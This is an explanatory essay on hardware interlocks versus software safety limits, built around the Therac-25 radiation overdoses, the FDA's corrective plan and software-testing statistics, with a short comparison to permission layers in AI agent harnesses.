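# Hardware interlocks and software limits: from the Therac-25 to AI agent permissions

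## Control systems, safety functions and interlocks

An interlock is a device or check that prevents a hazardous action until a stated condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, does not heat with its door open, and most washing machines keep the door locked while the drum turns. In factories, hospitals and chemical plants, interlocks protect people from machinery that can crush, burn or irradiate them. Engineers can build an interlock from switches, cams and relays that act directly on the machine's power, or they can write it into the program that runs the machine. Safety engineers have long preferred to keep the equipment that prevents accidents separate from that program. The best-known exception is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced hardware interlocks with software checks. The same choice has come up again with AI agents, which can delete files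 or send messages and whose limits are mostly software.

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety equipment that works on electrical principles, including computers. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) is a final draft of the part that contains the definitions, and iTeh Standards' *IEC 61508-4:2010* is a catalogue entry for a later edition.

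### Control functions and safety functions

A control system is the equipment and software that make a machine do its ordinary work. It receives signals from the machine and the operator, and sends signals that start motors, open valves or switch heaters. Each job it does as part of that work is a control function, such as an oven thermostat switching the heater on and off to hold 180 degrees.

A safety function is an action meant to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard (a potential source of harm) arises. The same oven may have a thermal cut-out, which disconnects the heater if the temperature climbs far past any cooking setting. A usable description of a safety function gives the trigger, the action and the time allowed. In an example from IEC's overview of the standard (2022), a certain valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to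 prevent a rupture.

The loss of a production function is at most an inconvenience, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Principles for the Design of Safe Control Systems* (2011), whereas the loss of a safety function can injure or kill. A safety function can also fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. A cook will notice a broken oven thermostat the same evening, but a broken cut-out has no effect until the oven overheats. *Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), written for NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety, warns designers about these hidden failures.

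Some hazards don't need a safety function. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives priority to removing hazards through design. For example, rollers too weak to hurt a hand need no interlock. One computer can perform both control and safety functions, and the IEC's definitions allow a designer to put a safety function inside the control system or in separate equipment dedicated to safety.

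### One guard switch, wired two ways

One example is a machine with motor-driven rollers behind a hinged guard. Operators open the guard several times a day to clear jams. The safety function is to stop the rollers whenever the guard is open. A switch on the hinge detects the guard's position.

In the *wired guard*, the motor's current runs through the switch. Opening the guard forces the contacts apart, which cuts the current, and the rollers coast to a stop. A large motor draws more current than a small switch can carry, so the switch usually feeds the coil of a contactor, a heavy electrically operated switch in the motor's supply that opens when its coil loses current. Stopping the motor then also depends on the contactor, but still not on a program.

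In the *programmed guard*, the same switch connects to an input of a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that already runs the rollers. Many times a second, the program reads its inputs, runs its instructions and sets its outputs. One output holds the contactor closed, and one instruction turns that output off if the input shows an open guard.

On an ordinary day an operator could not tell the two machines apart. They differ in what has to work for the operator to be safe:

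| Step | Wired guard | Programmed guard |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the open guard | The guard moves the switch, and the contacts part | The guard moves the switch, and the contacts part |
| Carrying the signal | No stray connection bridges the contacts | No stray connection bridges the contacts, and the PLC's input circuit registers the change |
| Working out what to do | No such step | The processor is running; the program reads the right input, often enough, in every operating mode; no other instruction turns the motor output back on |
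| Cutting the power | The contactor opens | The PLC's output circuit switches off, and the contactor opens |
| Stopping the motion | The rollers stop before a hand reaches them | The rollers stop before a hand reaches them, despite the time the program takes |

The ILO Encyclopaedia treats such a chain as components in series, so the function works only if every component does. A component's reliability is the probability that it works throughout a given period. If components fail independently, the reliability of the chain is the product of their reliabilities. Suppose each physical component has a reliability of 0.99. The wired guard has three (switch, wiring and contactor), so its reliability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The programmed guard adds an input circuit, a processor and an output circuit, which lowers the figure to 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The programmed guard is about twice as likely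 to fail, and this calculation still overestimates its reliability because it leaves out faults in the program.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats every element that a safety function requires as safety-related, including utilities such as the power supply. A program that the function depends on is therefore safety-related too. SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail*, an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals, describes installations, often seen in practice, that had excellent interlock switches and a self-checking relay whose output went only to a programmable logic controller (PLC). That arrangement is not necessarily wrong, but someone must then verify the PLC and its program, which some people never consider. The remedy is to have the relay control the power outputs directly.

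The wired guard is a hardware interlock, which works physically or electrically whatever the control software does. The programmed guard is a software limit, a restriction that exists only as a check made by program code. They differ in whether the rollers could turn with the guard open if the program went wrong in the worst possible way. With the wired guard they could not. A wired guard remains a hardware interlock even if a PLC also reads its switch, for instance to display a message.

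Hardware interlocks can be badly designed. The trade magazine ISHN describes a guard switch that relies on a spring to open its contacts. If the spring breaks or a contact welds shut, the machine keeps running when the guard is opened, and anyone can defeat the switch by pressing its plunger. A cam on the hinge that forces the contacts open prevents these faults. People also remove interlocks. The NIOSH guidelines describe a woman who hurt her hand in a machine that trimmed plastic bottles. Its safety doors had originally shut the machine off when opened, but a manager had ordered them removed to make jams easier to reach.

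### Safe states and single points of failure

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm. The rollers are safe when they are stopped, a radiation machine when its beam is off, and an electric kettle when it is standing unplugged on the worktop. Designers prefer safe states that need no power, because then a cut cable or a blown fuse produces the safe state by itself. The ILO Encyclopaedia calls such a failure non-dangerous. A welded contact that keeps the motor running is a dangerous failure.

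Switching off does not make every system safe. The IEC notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while control continues. A car at motorway speed, for example, has to be steered to a stop before its passengers are safe.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone is enough to lose the safety function. In a home with one smoke alarm, the alarm's battery is a single point of failure. Both guards have many, since each is a single chain, and the programmed guard has more than the wired one. The NIOSH guidelines describe a 1967 accident on a press designed to move only when palm buttons were pressed, so that the worker's hands stayed clear of the ram. The worker was pressing only the right-hand button, and his left hand was under the ram, when the press cycled. Investigators traced the accident to a broken case on one small switch in the left-hand control.

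The usual remedy is a second path to the same result. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a guard door on an assembly line for small plastic parts, where a single path with a positively operated switch is enough because a failure would cause slight injury at worst. Its other example is the guard door on an injection moulding machine, whose closing tool can cause serious injury. The European standard EN 201 requires three paths for that door, two electrical and one mostly hydraulic. A second path helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first, so that the same cause does not disable both.

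When a safety function relies on a single path, it depends entirely on the quality of that path's parts. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that a European machinery standard, EN ISO 13849-1, gives a single path its better rating only if it is built from "well-tried" components. These components either have a record of success in similar uses or were built and verified on principles suited to safety. PLCs and microprocessors do not generally qualify.

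### Random and systematic failures

Equipment fails in two quite different ways. A random hardware failure comes from wear or physical breakdown. Nobody can predict when a particular light bulb will burn out, but a manufacturer can run a thousand bulbs until they fail and calculate how long they last on average. Engineers can therefore estimate the rates of random failures and, as with the guards above, multiply them.

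A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, code or configuration, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. A heating timer whose program ignores summer time will be an hour out every spring, and so will any replacement of the same model. Hardware can also fail systematically. If a designer specifies a switch that cannot withstand the machine's vibration, every machine of that design has the same weakness. Repair can restore a worn part, but removing a systematic failure requires a change to the design or to the way people make or use the equipment.

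Software has no parts that wear, so its own failures are all systematic. The IEC defines it as an "intellectual creation", independent of the medium that records it, and adds that nobody can maintain software, only modify it. Given the same code, the same stored data and the same inputs at the same moments, a working processor produces the same output every time. So if the programmed guard leaves the motor running, either a hardware part failed, such as a memory chip or an output transistor, or the processor correctly carried out instructions that were wrong for the situation.

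Software failures can still look random. Suppose an error takes effect only when the guard opens within a few thousandths of a second of some other signal. The error is always present, but those conditions arise irregularly, so the machine may run for months between failures with no visible pattern. To give such a failure a rate, an engineer would need to know how often the conditions will occur in service. The IEC's position is that this usually can't be done accurately for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The same 1997 text does define "software safety integrity" as a measure of how likely software is to perform its safety functions, so the IEC kept the idea of likelihood while doubting that it could be calculated the way one calculates the life of a relay.

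Some evidence of how much these built-in errors matter in practice comes from an HSE study, cited in the IEC's overview, of 34 incidents in which control systems failed at chemical plants and on machinery. HSE traced the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases, to design and implementation in 15%, and to installation and commissioning in 6%. More than 60% of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service, and changes made afterwards account for another 20%. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints an analysis first published in 1995, though HSE maintains that its lessons still apply. The categories also record when a failure originated, which is not quite the same as whether it was systematic, but specification is the largest category, and wear cannot explain a fault in a specification.

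### AI agents, tool calls and permissions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software to call and run external tools. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as which file to delete. The harness is the ordinary program that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. The permission layer is the set of rules that decide which of the agent's actions go ahead, together with the code that enforces them.

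The harness in *SemaClaw* (2026) has a simple permission layer. Internal tools, such as the one that retrieves the agent's stored notes, run without asking the user. External tools, including file operations and outbound network requests, by default wait for the user to approve each call. This check is a software limit, like the programmed guard, because only code in the harness blocks an unapproved call. That code can contain errors, and according to *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), AI systems have generated some of the modules that enforce agents' permissions.

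## The Therac-25 and the interlocks it left out

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to treat tumours. It aimed the electrons directly at shallow tumours, and for deeper ones it fired them into a target to produce X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had a commercial version ready in late 1982 and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses, in one case around a hundred times the prescribed amount.

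Leveson and Turner (1993) give the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson (1995) points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and AECL released little about how it developed its software. There is therefore much better evidence of what the machine did than of why the company designed it that way.

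### From the Therac-20 to the Therac-25

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 could produce X-rays or electrons. The partners made each by adding a small computer to an older CGR machine that already had a history of clinical use without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to operate, and the partners kept the industry's standard hardware interlocks.

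AECL planned the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Because the computer could monitor the hardware as well as run it, the company decided not to duplicate all the safety mechanisms of the earlier machines, and relied on software in place of some hardware guards. Leveson and Turner write that this choice was becoming more common at the time, among companies that thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or that trusted software more.

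The Therac-25 still had some hardware protection, an interlock system that cut the power when a hardware part malfunctioned and that the computer monitored. But unlike the Therac-20, it had no independent circuits to check how the machine was spreading the electron beam, and no mechanical interlocks to enforce safe operation of the machine as a whole.

One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents.

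### What the turntable had to do

The beam that leaves the accelerator is narrow and dangerous to living tissue. Equipment mounted on a rotating turntable makes it usable, and each kind of treatment needs different equipment:

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam's path | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that scan the beam to spread it out, and an ion chamber that measures the dose | Electrons at 5 to 25 million electron volts |
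| X-ray | A target, a cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays, and an ion chamber | Electrons at 25 million electron volts, with about 100 times the current |
| Field light | A mirror and a lamp that show where the beam will fall | None |

X-ray treatment needs a much larger current than electron treatment because the filter absorbs most of the beam. So the worst hazard in a machine with both modes is the X-ray current flowing while the target and filter are out of the way, which gives the patient a huge dose.

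The machine had to keep the beam off unless the turntable held the right equipment for that beam. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks for this. The Therac-25 relied on a software limit instead. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, and the program decided whether the beam could come on.

### The fault tree of 1983

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. The analyst starts from a harmful event, lists its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and so on down the tree. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. With a probability for each cause at the bottom, the analyst can calculate the probability of the event at the top. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the causes are independent, and roughly add at an OR gate if the probabilities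 are small.

AECL's tree rested on three assumptions about the computer:

- Testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained.
- Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Errors in running the program come from faulty hardware components or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

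The statement about wear is true, but together the assumptions limit the analysis to random hardware failures and leave out systematic software failures.

The fault tree still included boxes for computer errors. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Its report justified neither number. Because AECL had excluded programming errors, the figures could cover only the chance that a failed component or a stray particle would cause a wrong selection, although the labels seem to cover any cause.

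Suppose the chance of a wrong selection through hardware really was 10⁻¹¹, and the chance through a programming error was one in a million. Either cause is enough on its own, so they meet at an OR gate, and the total is one in a million to within a thousandth of a percent. If the hardware figure were too low by a factor of a thousand, correcting it would raise the total by only about 1 percent. A precise figure for the smaller cause is therefore almost no use for estimating the hazard when the analyst has left out the larger one.

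### Six overdoses

When the first known accident happened, the Therac-25 had been in clinical use since 1983. Doses below are in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment is usually about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. The overdoses hit much smaller areas of the body. Nobody knows the exact doses, so the figures here are later estimates by physicists and AECL staff.

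| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November, having suffered severe damage to the hip | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts and recovered with a minor disability | Unknown |
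| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Unseen edit |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Unseen edit |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose, having already had terminal cancer | Counter |

Nobody diagnosed the three accidents of 1985 correctly at the time. After the first, the physicist at the Marietta clinic asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued in November, but AECL still did not investigate.

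At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds, and the display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing a key to proceed until the machine had stopped five times. AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected that one of the turntable switches had failed briefly. It changed the position signal to tolerate the failure of any single switch and added software checks. The company then claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, although it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause.

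That claim misled the staff at the Yakima clinic. When a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985, they considered a chemotherapy reaction and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The clinic's physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because the manufacturer had just added safety devices, and he cited the factor of 100,000.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended checking the turntable independently of the computer, using a potentiometer, a simple electrical part whose output varies with the angle of a shaft. Canada's radiation regulator made the same request in November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated it in January 1986. AECL did not install one until after two more patients had received fatal overdoses at Tyler.

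### Tyler: an edit that the program did not see

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler entered a prescription for 180 rads of electrons. Most of her patients received X-rays, so out of habit she typed "x" for the mode instead of "e". She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

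The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It had gone into a treatment pause, which the operator could end with one key, rather than a treatment suspend, which required a full reset. The display showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him a second time. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

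Engineers from AECL tested the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54, and the clinic put it back into service. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will. The overdose occurred only if the operator edited the prescription quickly.

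The cause was a race condition, an error whose effect depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to act. The Therac-25's program ran several tasks together, and they exchanged information through shared variables. Nothing made one task wait until another had finished. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the sequence from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The operator types a mode and an energy. The keyboard task stores them in a variable of two bytes. Once the cursor has reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the task sets a flag that marks data entry as complete.
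2. A subroutine named Datent reads one byte of the variable, looks up the beam settings for that mode, and sends them to the hardware.
3. A separate task reads the other byte and moves the turntable to the position for that mode.
4. Datent calls a subroutine that sets several bending magnets. This takes about 8 seconds, during which a delay routine runs several times.
5. The delay routine looks for edits, but only while a second flag is set, and it clears that flag at the end of its own first run. It misses any edit made during the later runs.
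6. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are up. The keyboard task stores the new mode, and the turntable moves to the electron position. Datent does not read its byte again. It finds data entry marked as complete and lets the machine go on to the next phase.

The turntable was then in the position for electrons, but the beam settings were for X-rays. The screen showed "e", as the operator intended. The program appears not to have checked the turntable's position against the beam settings.

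The data-entry flag was also flawed because it showed that the cursor had visited the command line but not whether it was still there. AECL's repair kept the second flag set until all the magnets were ready, and added a variable to show when the cursor was not on the command line.

The Therac-25's failure was systematic, though it looked random. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. The fault appeared only when the operator typed quickly, so she became more likely to trigger it as she got better at her job.

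### Why the machine reported a low dose

The display at Tyler was harmful because it gave the operator a reason to continue. An ion chamber measures the electric charge produced when radiation knocks electrons off the gas atoms inside it. This works as long as the charge rises in proportion to the radiation.

At Tyler the beam had the large current meant for X-rays, and nothing was spreading it out. It ionised the gas in the machine's ion chambers so densely that they saturated, and their readings stopped keeping pace with the dose. The display therefore showed a small fraction of the prescribed dose while the patient was receiving many times more than prescribed. Hager first measured the overdose at about 804 rads, then realised that his own ion chamber had saturated too. After adjusting his equipment he could say only that the dose was above 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000.

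The field-light position had an even simpler defect. It had no ion chamber, since nobody expected a beam there.

The Therac-25 also monitored each pulse of the beam, and this check did shut the beam off at Tyler. But it needed three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose.

The operators had little reason to distrust the display. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible. On some days the machine at one clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions. Pressing the key to proceed had become routine, much as factory workers learn to get round an interlock that keeps stopping them.

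### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

The accident at Yakima on 17 January 1987 had a different cause. The patient was due to receive 86 rads in total. After two small exposures for film, the operator moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position. The console showed that the beam was ready, and he turned it on. It stopped after 5 or 6 seconds with no dose displayed, and he pressed the key to proceed. Both times the beam came on, the turntable was still in the field-light position.

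While the Therac-25 waited for the operator to finish setting up, a subroutine named Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a variable named Class3. The programmer used Class3 as a yes-or-no signal, in which any nonzero value meant that the turntable's position still needed checking. Another task read Class3 and, if it was not zero, compared the turntable's position with the prescription and recorded a fault if they disagreed. If Class3 was zero, the task skipped the comparison. Set-Up Test allowed treatment to go ahead when it found no recorded fault.

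Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 reset it to 0. As a result, the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the machine could switch on the full 25-million-volt beam with no target in its path and no magnets spreading it.

The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the counter, Class3, returned to zero about every 26 seconds, and the error was possible only for an instant each time. AECL's engineers first spent a week checking the hardware and found nothing wrong. They then made a small change to the software so that it set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

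The errors at Tyler and Yakima were in different parts of the program, so repairing one did not fix the other. Nobody knows which errors caused the three accidents of 1985. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought that the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the one at Yakima in 1987. If so, AECL spent the time between the two accidents wrongly believing that a switch had caused the first.

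### The same bug on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre taught students on the machine, and whenever a new class began, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then disappeared for months. Borger noticed that new students made many kinds of mistake and corrected them in unusual ways. He found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and traced them to the same bug that had caused the Tyler overdoses.

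On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because independent protective circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on in the wrong condition. The program could send the same wrong settings on both machines, but only the Therac-25 would deliver the resulting dose to a patient.

Comparing the Therac-25 with the older Therac-20 comes as close to a controlled experiment as accident history usually allows, although the Therac-25 had a new kind of accelerator and the machines differed in many other ways. The comparison covers only the Tyler bug, because Leveson and Turner do not report the Yakima counter on the Therac-20. Still, it supports the fairly strong conclusion that, with the Therac-20's protective circuits in place, the editing error at Tyler would very probably have blown a fuse instead of killing two people.

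The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid the bug. The fuses had been blowing since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, but nobody traced them to the software until patients had died on the Therac-25. A blown fuse showed that the hardware had stopped something, but not what it had stopped. If someone had investigated each one, AECL could have learned about the problem in the code it was reusing.

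Safe use of the Therac-20 was therefore weak evidence that its software was safe. *Medical Devices* similarly distinguishes reliability from safety in the Therac-25, whose software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The software was highly reliable in that it rarely failed, but AECL mistook this for safety, which depends on what happens when the software does fail.

### The FDA and the corrective plan

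AECL could sell the Therac-25 without the FDA's full approval by notifying the agency and showing that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on the market. After the second Tyler accident, the Texas health department alerted the FDA, which began to investigate.

AECL's immediate remedy was a letter asking users to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and disable the switch underneath with tape. On 2 May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective. It objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger, and ordered the company to produce a corrective action plan.

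AECL revised the plan five times over thirteen months. The FDA kept asking for documents that AECL did not have, including a proper test plan for the software. Even at the final stage, a reviewer complained that AECL's test data appeared to prove that the repair for the Tyler bug did not work. It turned out a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

After the second Yakima accident, the FDA stopped accepting software repairs alone and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo, "I am not convinced that there are not other software glitches". The FDA and its Canadian counterpart also had AECL recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment, and that recommendation lasted until August 1987.

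The most important additions in the final plan were these:

- *A hardware single-pulse shutdown.* An accelerator delivers its beam in pulses. The new circuit cuts the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, without waiting for two more and without relying on the software. AECL added a similar check to the program as well.
- *Turntable interlocks.* The beam cannot come on while the turntable is in the field-light position or between positions. A link to the bending magnets ensures that the target and filter are in place when the operator selects X-rays.
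- *A turntable potentiometer.* It shows operators the exact position of the turntable, as the Hamilton consultant had recommended nearly two years earlier.
- *No quick restarts.* Any interruption related to the dose leads to a treatment suspend, so the operator has to enter the prescription again.

A position check alone might not have prevented the Tyler deaths. The turntable had moved to the electron position, as the corrected prescription required, but the beam settings were wrong. The single-pulse shutdown is more general because it responds to a dangerous pulse whatever the cause, though it shares a weakness with the dose display, since both rely on signals from the ion chambers. Some users had asked for an additional fixed ion chamber, but AECL left it out of the plan and offered it as an option.

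### No credit for software

AECL also completed a new safety analysis in November 1988, which included software and treated it very differently from the 1983 fault tree. The analysts went through the machine's parts one at a time and asked what would happen if each part failed. They did not try to predict how software might go wrong, and they counted any combination of software faults as a single event. If software had started the problem, they gave no credit for other software that might have limited the damage.

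The Yakima accident shows how this no-credit rule works. Suppose that a software fault leaves the turntable in the field-light position and switches on the beam. The program contains a routine that checks the turntable, but the analyst must assume that this routine fails too, rather than multiply two small probabilities of failure. Only protections outside the software count, such as a hardware interlock. Without any, the analysis shows a single event that leads directly to an overdose.

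The rule is pessimistic, since a software check will often catch an error elsewhere in the software. But it fit the Yakima machine, where the fault in the counter disabled the check. It also removes the need to guess how likely each software fault is. Leveson and Turner call it reasonable and conservative.

Leveson and Turner are less impressed by the rest of AECL's safety analysis. To calculate overall probabilities, AECL gave every software event the same "generic failure rate", based on the past performance of the machine's software. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to every possible failure of a car. AECL also hired a consultant to read the riskiest parts of the program. The consultant found the code for shutting off the beam straightforward, and AECL added no further hardware interlocks for that function. For scanning the beam and selecting its energy, the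 consultant found no improper path through the code but could not be confident that none existed, because the code was too complex and time was short. AECL decided to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer for those two functions. These interlocks were the most significant of the ten hardware changes that the analysis recommended.

### Did the missing interlocks cause the deaths?

Popular accounts often oversimplify the case. Tom's Hardware's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* attributes the deaths to a software bug and describes a "move to software-only controls", although the Therac-25 kept some hardware protection. The larger claim that the missing interlocks caused the deaths also needs qualification.

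There is good evidence that interlocks would have prevented some of the accidents. For the two at Tyler, the evidence comes from the Therac-20. An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the second accident at Yakima. An interlock on the turntable would also have addressed that fault directly, because the turntable was in the wrong position. The causes of the three accidents in 1985 are unknown, so nobody can say with confidence that interlocks would have prevented them. An independent circuit might well have stopped those overdoses if it responded to the excessive beam.

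But a missing interlock hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. The Tyler patients needed both the bug and the lack of protection to come to harm, and on the Therac-20 the bug alone harmed no one. Leveson and Turner warn that accounts which blame a software error and stop there can be misleading and dangerous, because the next accident will probably happen in a different way. Replacing "software error" with "missing interlock" would repeat the mistake. They name four contributing factors:

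- AECL's management had no procedure for following up every reported incident.
- Its engineers put too much confidence in the software and left out hardware interlocks, which made the software a single point of failure.
- Its software engineering was presumably below an acceptable standard.
- Its risk assessments were unrealistic, and the company believed them.

The missing interlocks allowed an error in the program to harm a patient, and AECL's response to the reports it received explains why there were six accidents instead of one. AECL told the Marietta physicist that what he described was impossible. It blamed the Hamilton accident on a switch that it could not show to be faulty, and told the staff at Yakima and Tyler that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. According to Hager, it also told the Tyler clinic that it knew of no other radiation accidents.

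Other design choices made the individual accidents worse. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists several causes: software bugs, a poor user interface, an obscure error message, and the machine's failure to shut down permanently when something was clearly wrong. The first Tyler patient would have avoided the second exposure if Malfunction 54 had caused a suspend instead of a pause. Canada's regulator had asked for this kind of change for dose-rate malfunctions four months earlier. AECL had reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

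As far as the evidence can show, the Tyler deaths would not have happened if the machine had kept its hardware interlocks, and the same is very probably true of the later death at Yakima. The missing interlocks were also the only contributing factor that a designer could have corrected without knowing about any of the bugs. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They accept imperfect software in dangerous machines and think it should include its own protections, as long as it is not solely responsible for safety.

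### Thirty years later

Leveson (2017) returned to the case in *The Therac-25* and found that much of the industry had not learned from it. Software still often replaced standard hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Where designers kept the hardware backups, software often controlled them, and a backup controlled by software is not a hardware interlock, though it may look like one.

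She was just as critical of the numbers that companies use to justify such designs. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over thirty years, a probabilistic risk assessment had helped convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She preferred the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which allows only verifiable evidence and excludes predictions of probability. The Navy had lost one submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and none in the programme had been lost in the 54 years since. This record shows that a dangerous industry can make decisions without such predictions, but it does not prove that excluding them prevented losses, because other things about submarines also changed.

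According to Leveson, the Therac-25 is unusual because its known faults were coding errors, whereas nearly all software-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. In those accidents, the program does what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong, so better programming would not prevent them. A separate interlock still might, if its designers did not make the same mistake about what the machine needed to do.

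Her verdict is an expert's judgement in a short article, and she does not count how many designs have dropped their hardware backups. But overdoses in radiation therapy did continue. Saltzer (1996), in teaching notes that he updated until 2002, mentions a cobalt therapy machine in Panama that overdosed 28 patients in 2001, five of whom died.

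## What testing can show about software

At a meeting of Therac-25 users, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned him, he explained that he meant "2,700 hours of use". *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, adds that AECL did only a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and mostly tested the machine as a whole. Even if no dangerous failures had occurred in those 2,700 hours, that would have ruled out only failure rates higher than about one every 900 hours.

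That calculation is part of a general argument that nobody can test software to the reliability that the most dangerous machines need. The argument has five premises:

1. Some machines need extremely reliable software. In civil aircraft, for example, some equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
2. Software failures have a rate, even though the faults behind them are fixed.
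3. A test of T hours without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below about 3/T.
4. Nobody can test for long enough to bring 3/T down to the required rate.
5. No other evidence available before the machine enters service makes up the difference.

If all five are true, nobody can show in advance that the software is good enough. It may still be good enough, but its owners would find out only after a great deal of use.

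### Why a fixed fault can have a failure rate

The second premise seems to contradict the nature of systematic failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) accept that a program in isolation is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But they treat its inputs as random, which makes the timing of its failures random too.

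Suppose each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive each hour. The chance of getting through t hours without a failure is (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is almost exactly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. Engineers use the same formula for light bulbs and relays. But λ depends on how the program is used.

### The 3/T bound

If a program has failure rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A high rate makes a clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set its chance at 5 percent:

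e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T, a test of T hours would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95 percent upper limit. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/T. The same formulas apply to equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, if T is the number of demands instead of hours.

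| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour | 2,700 | 16 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
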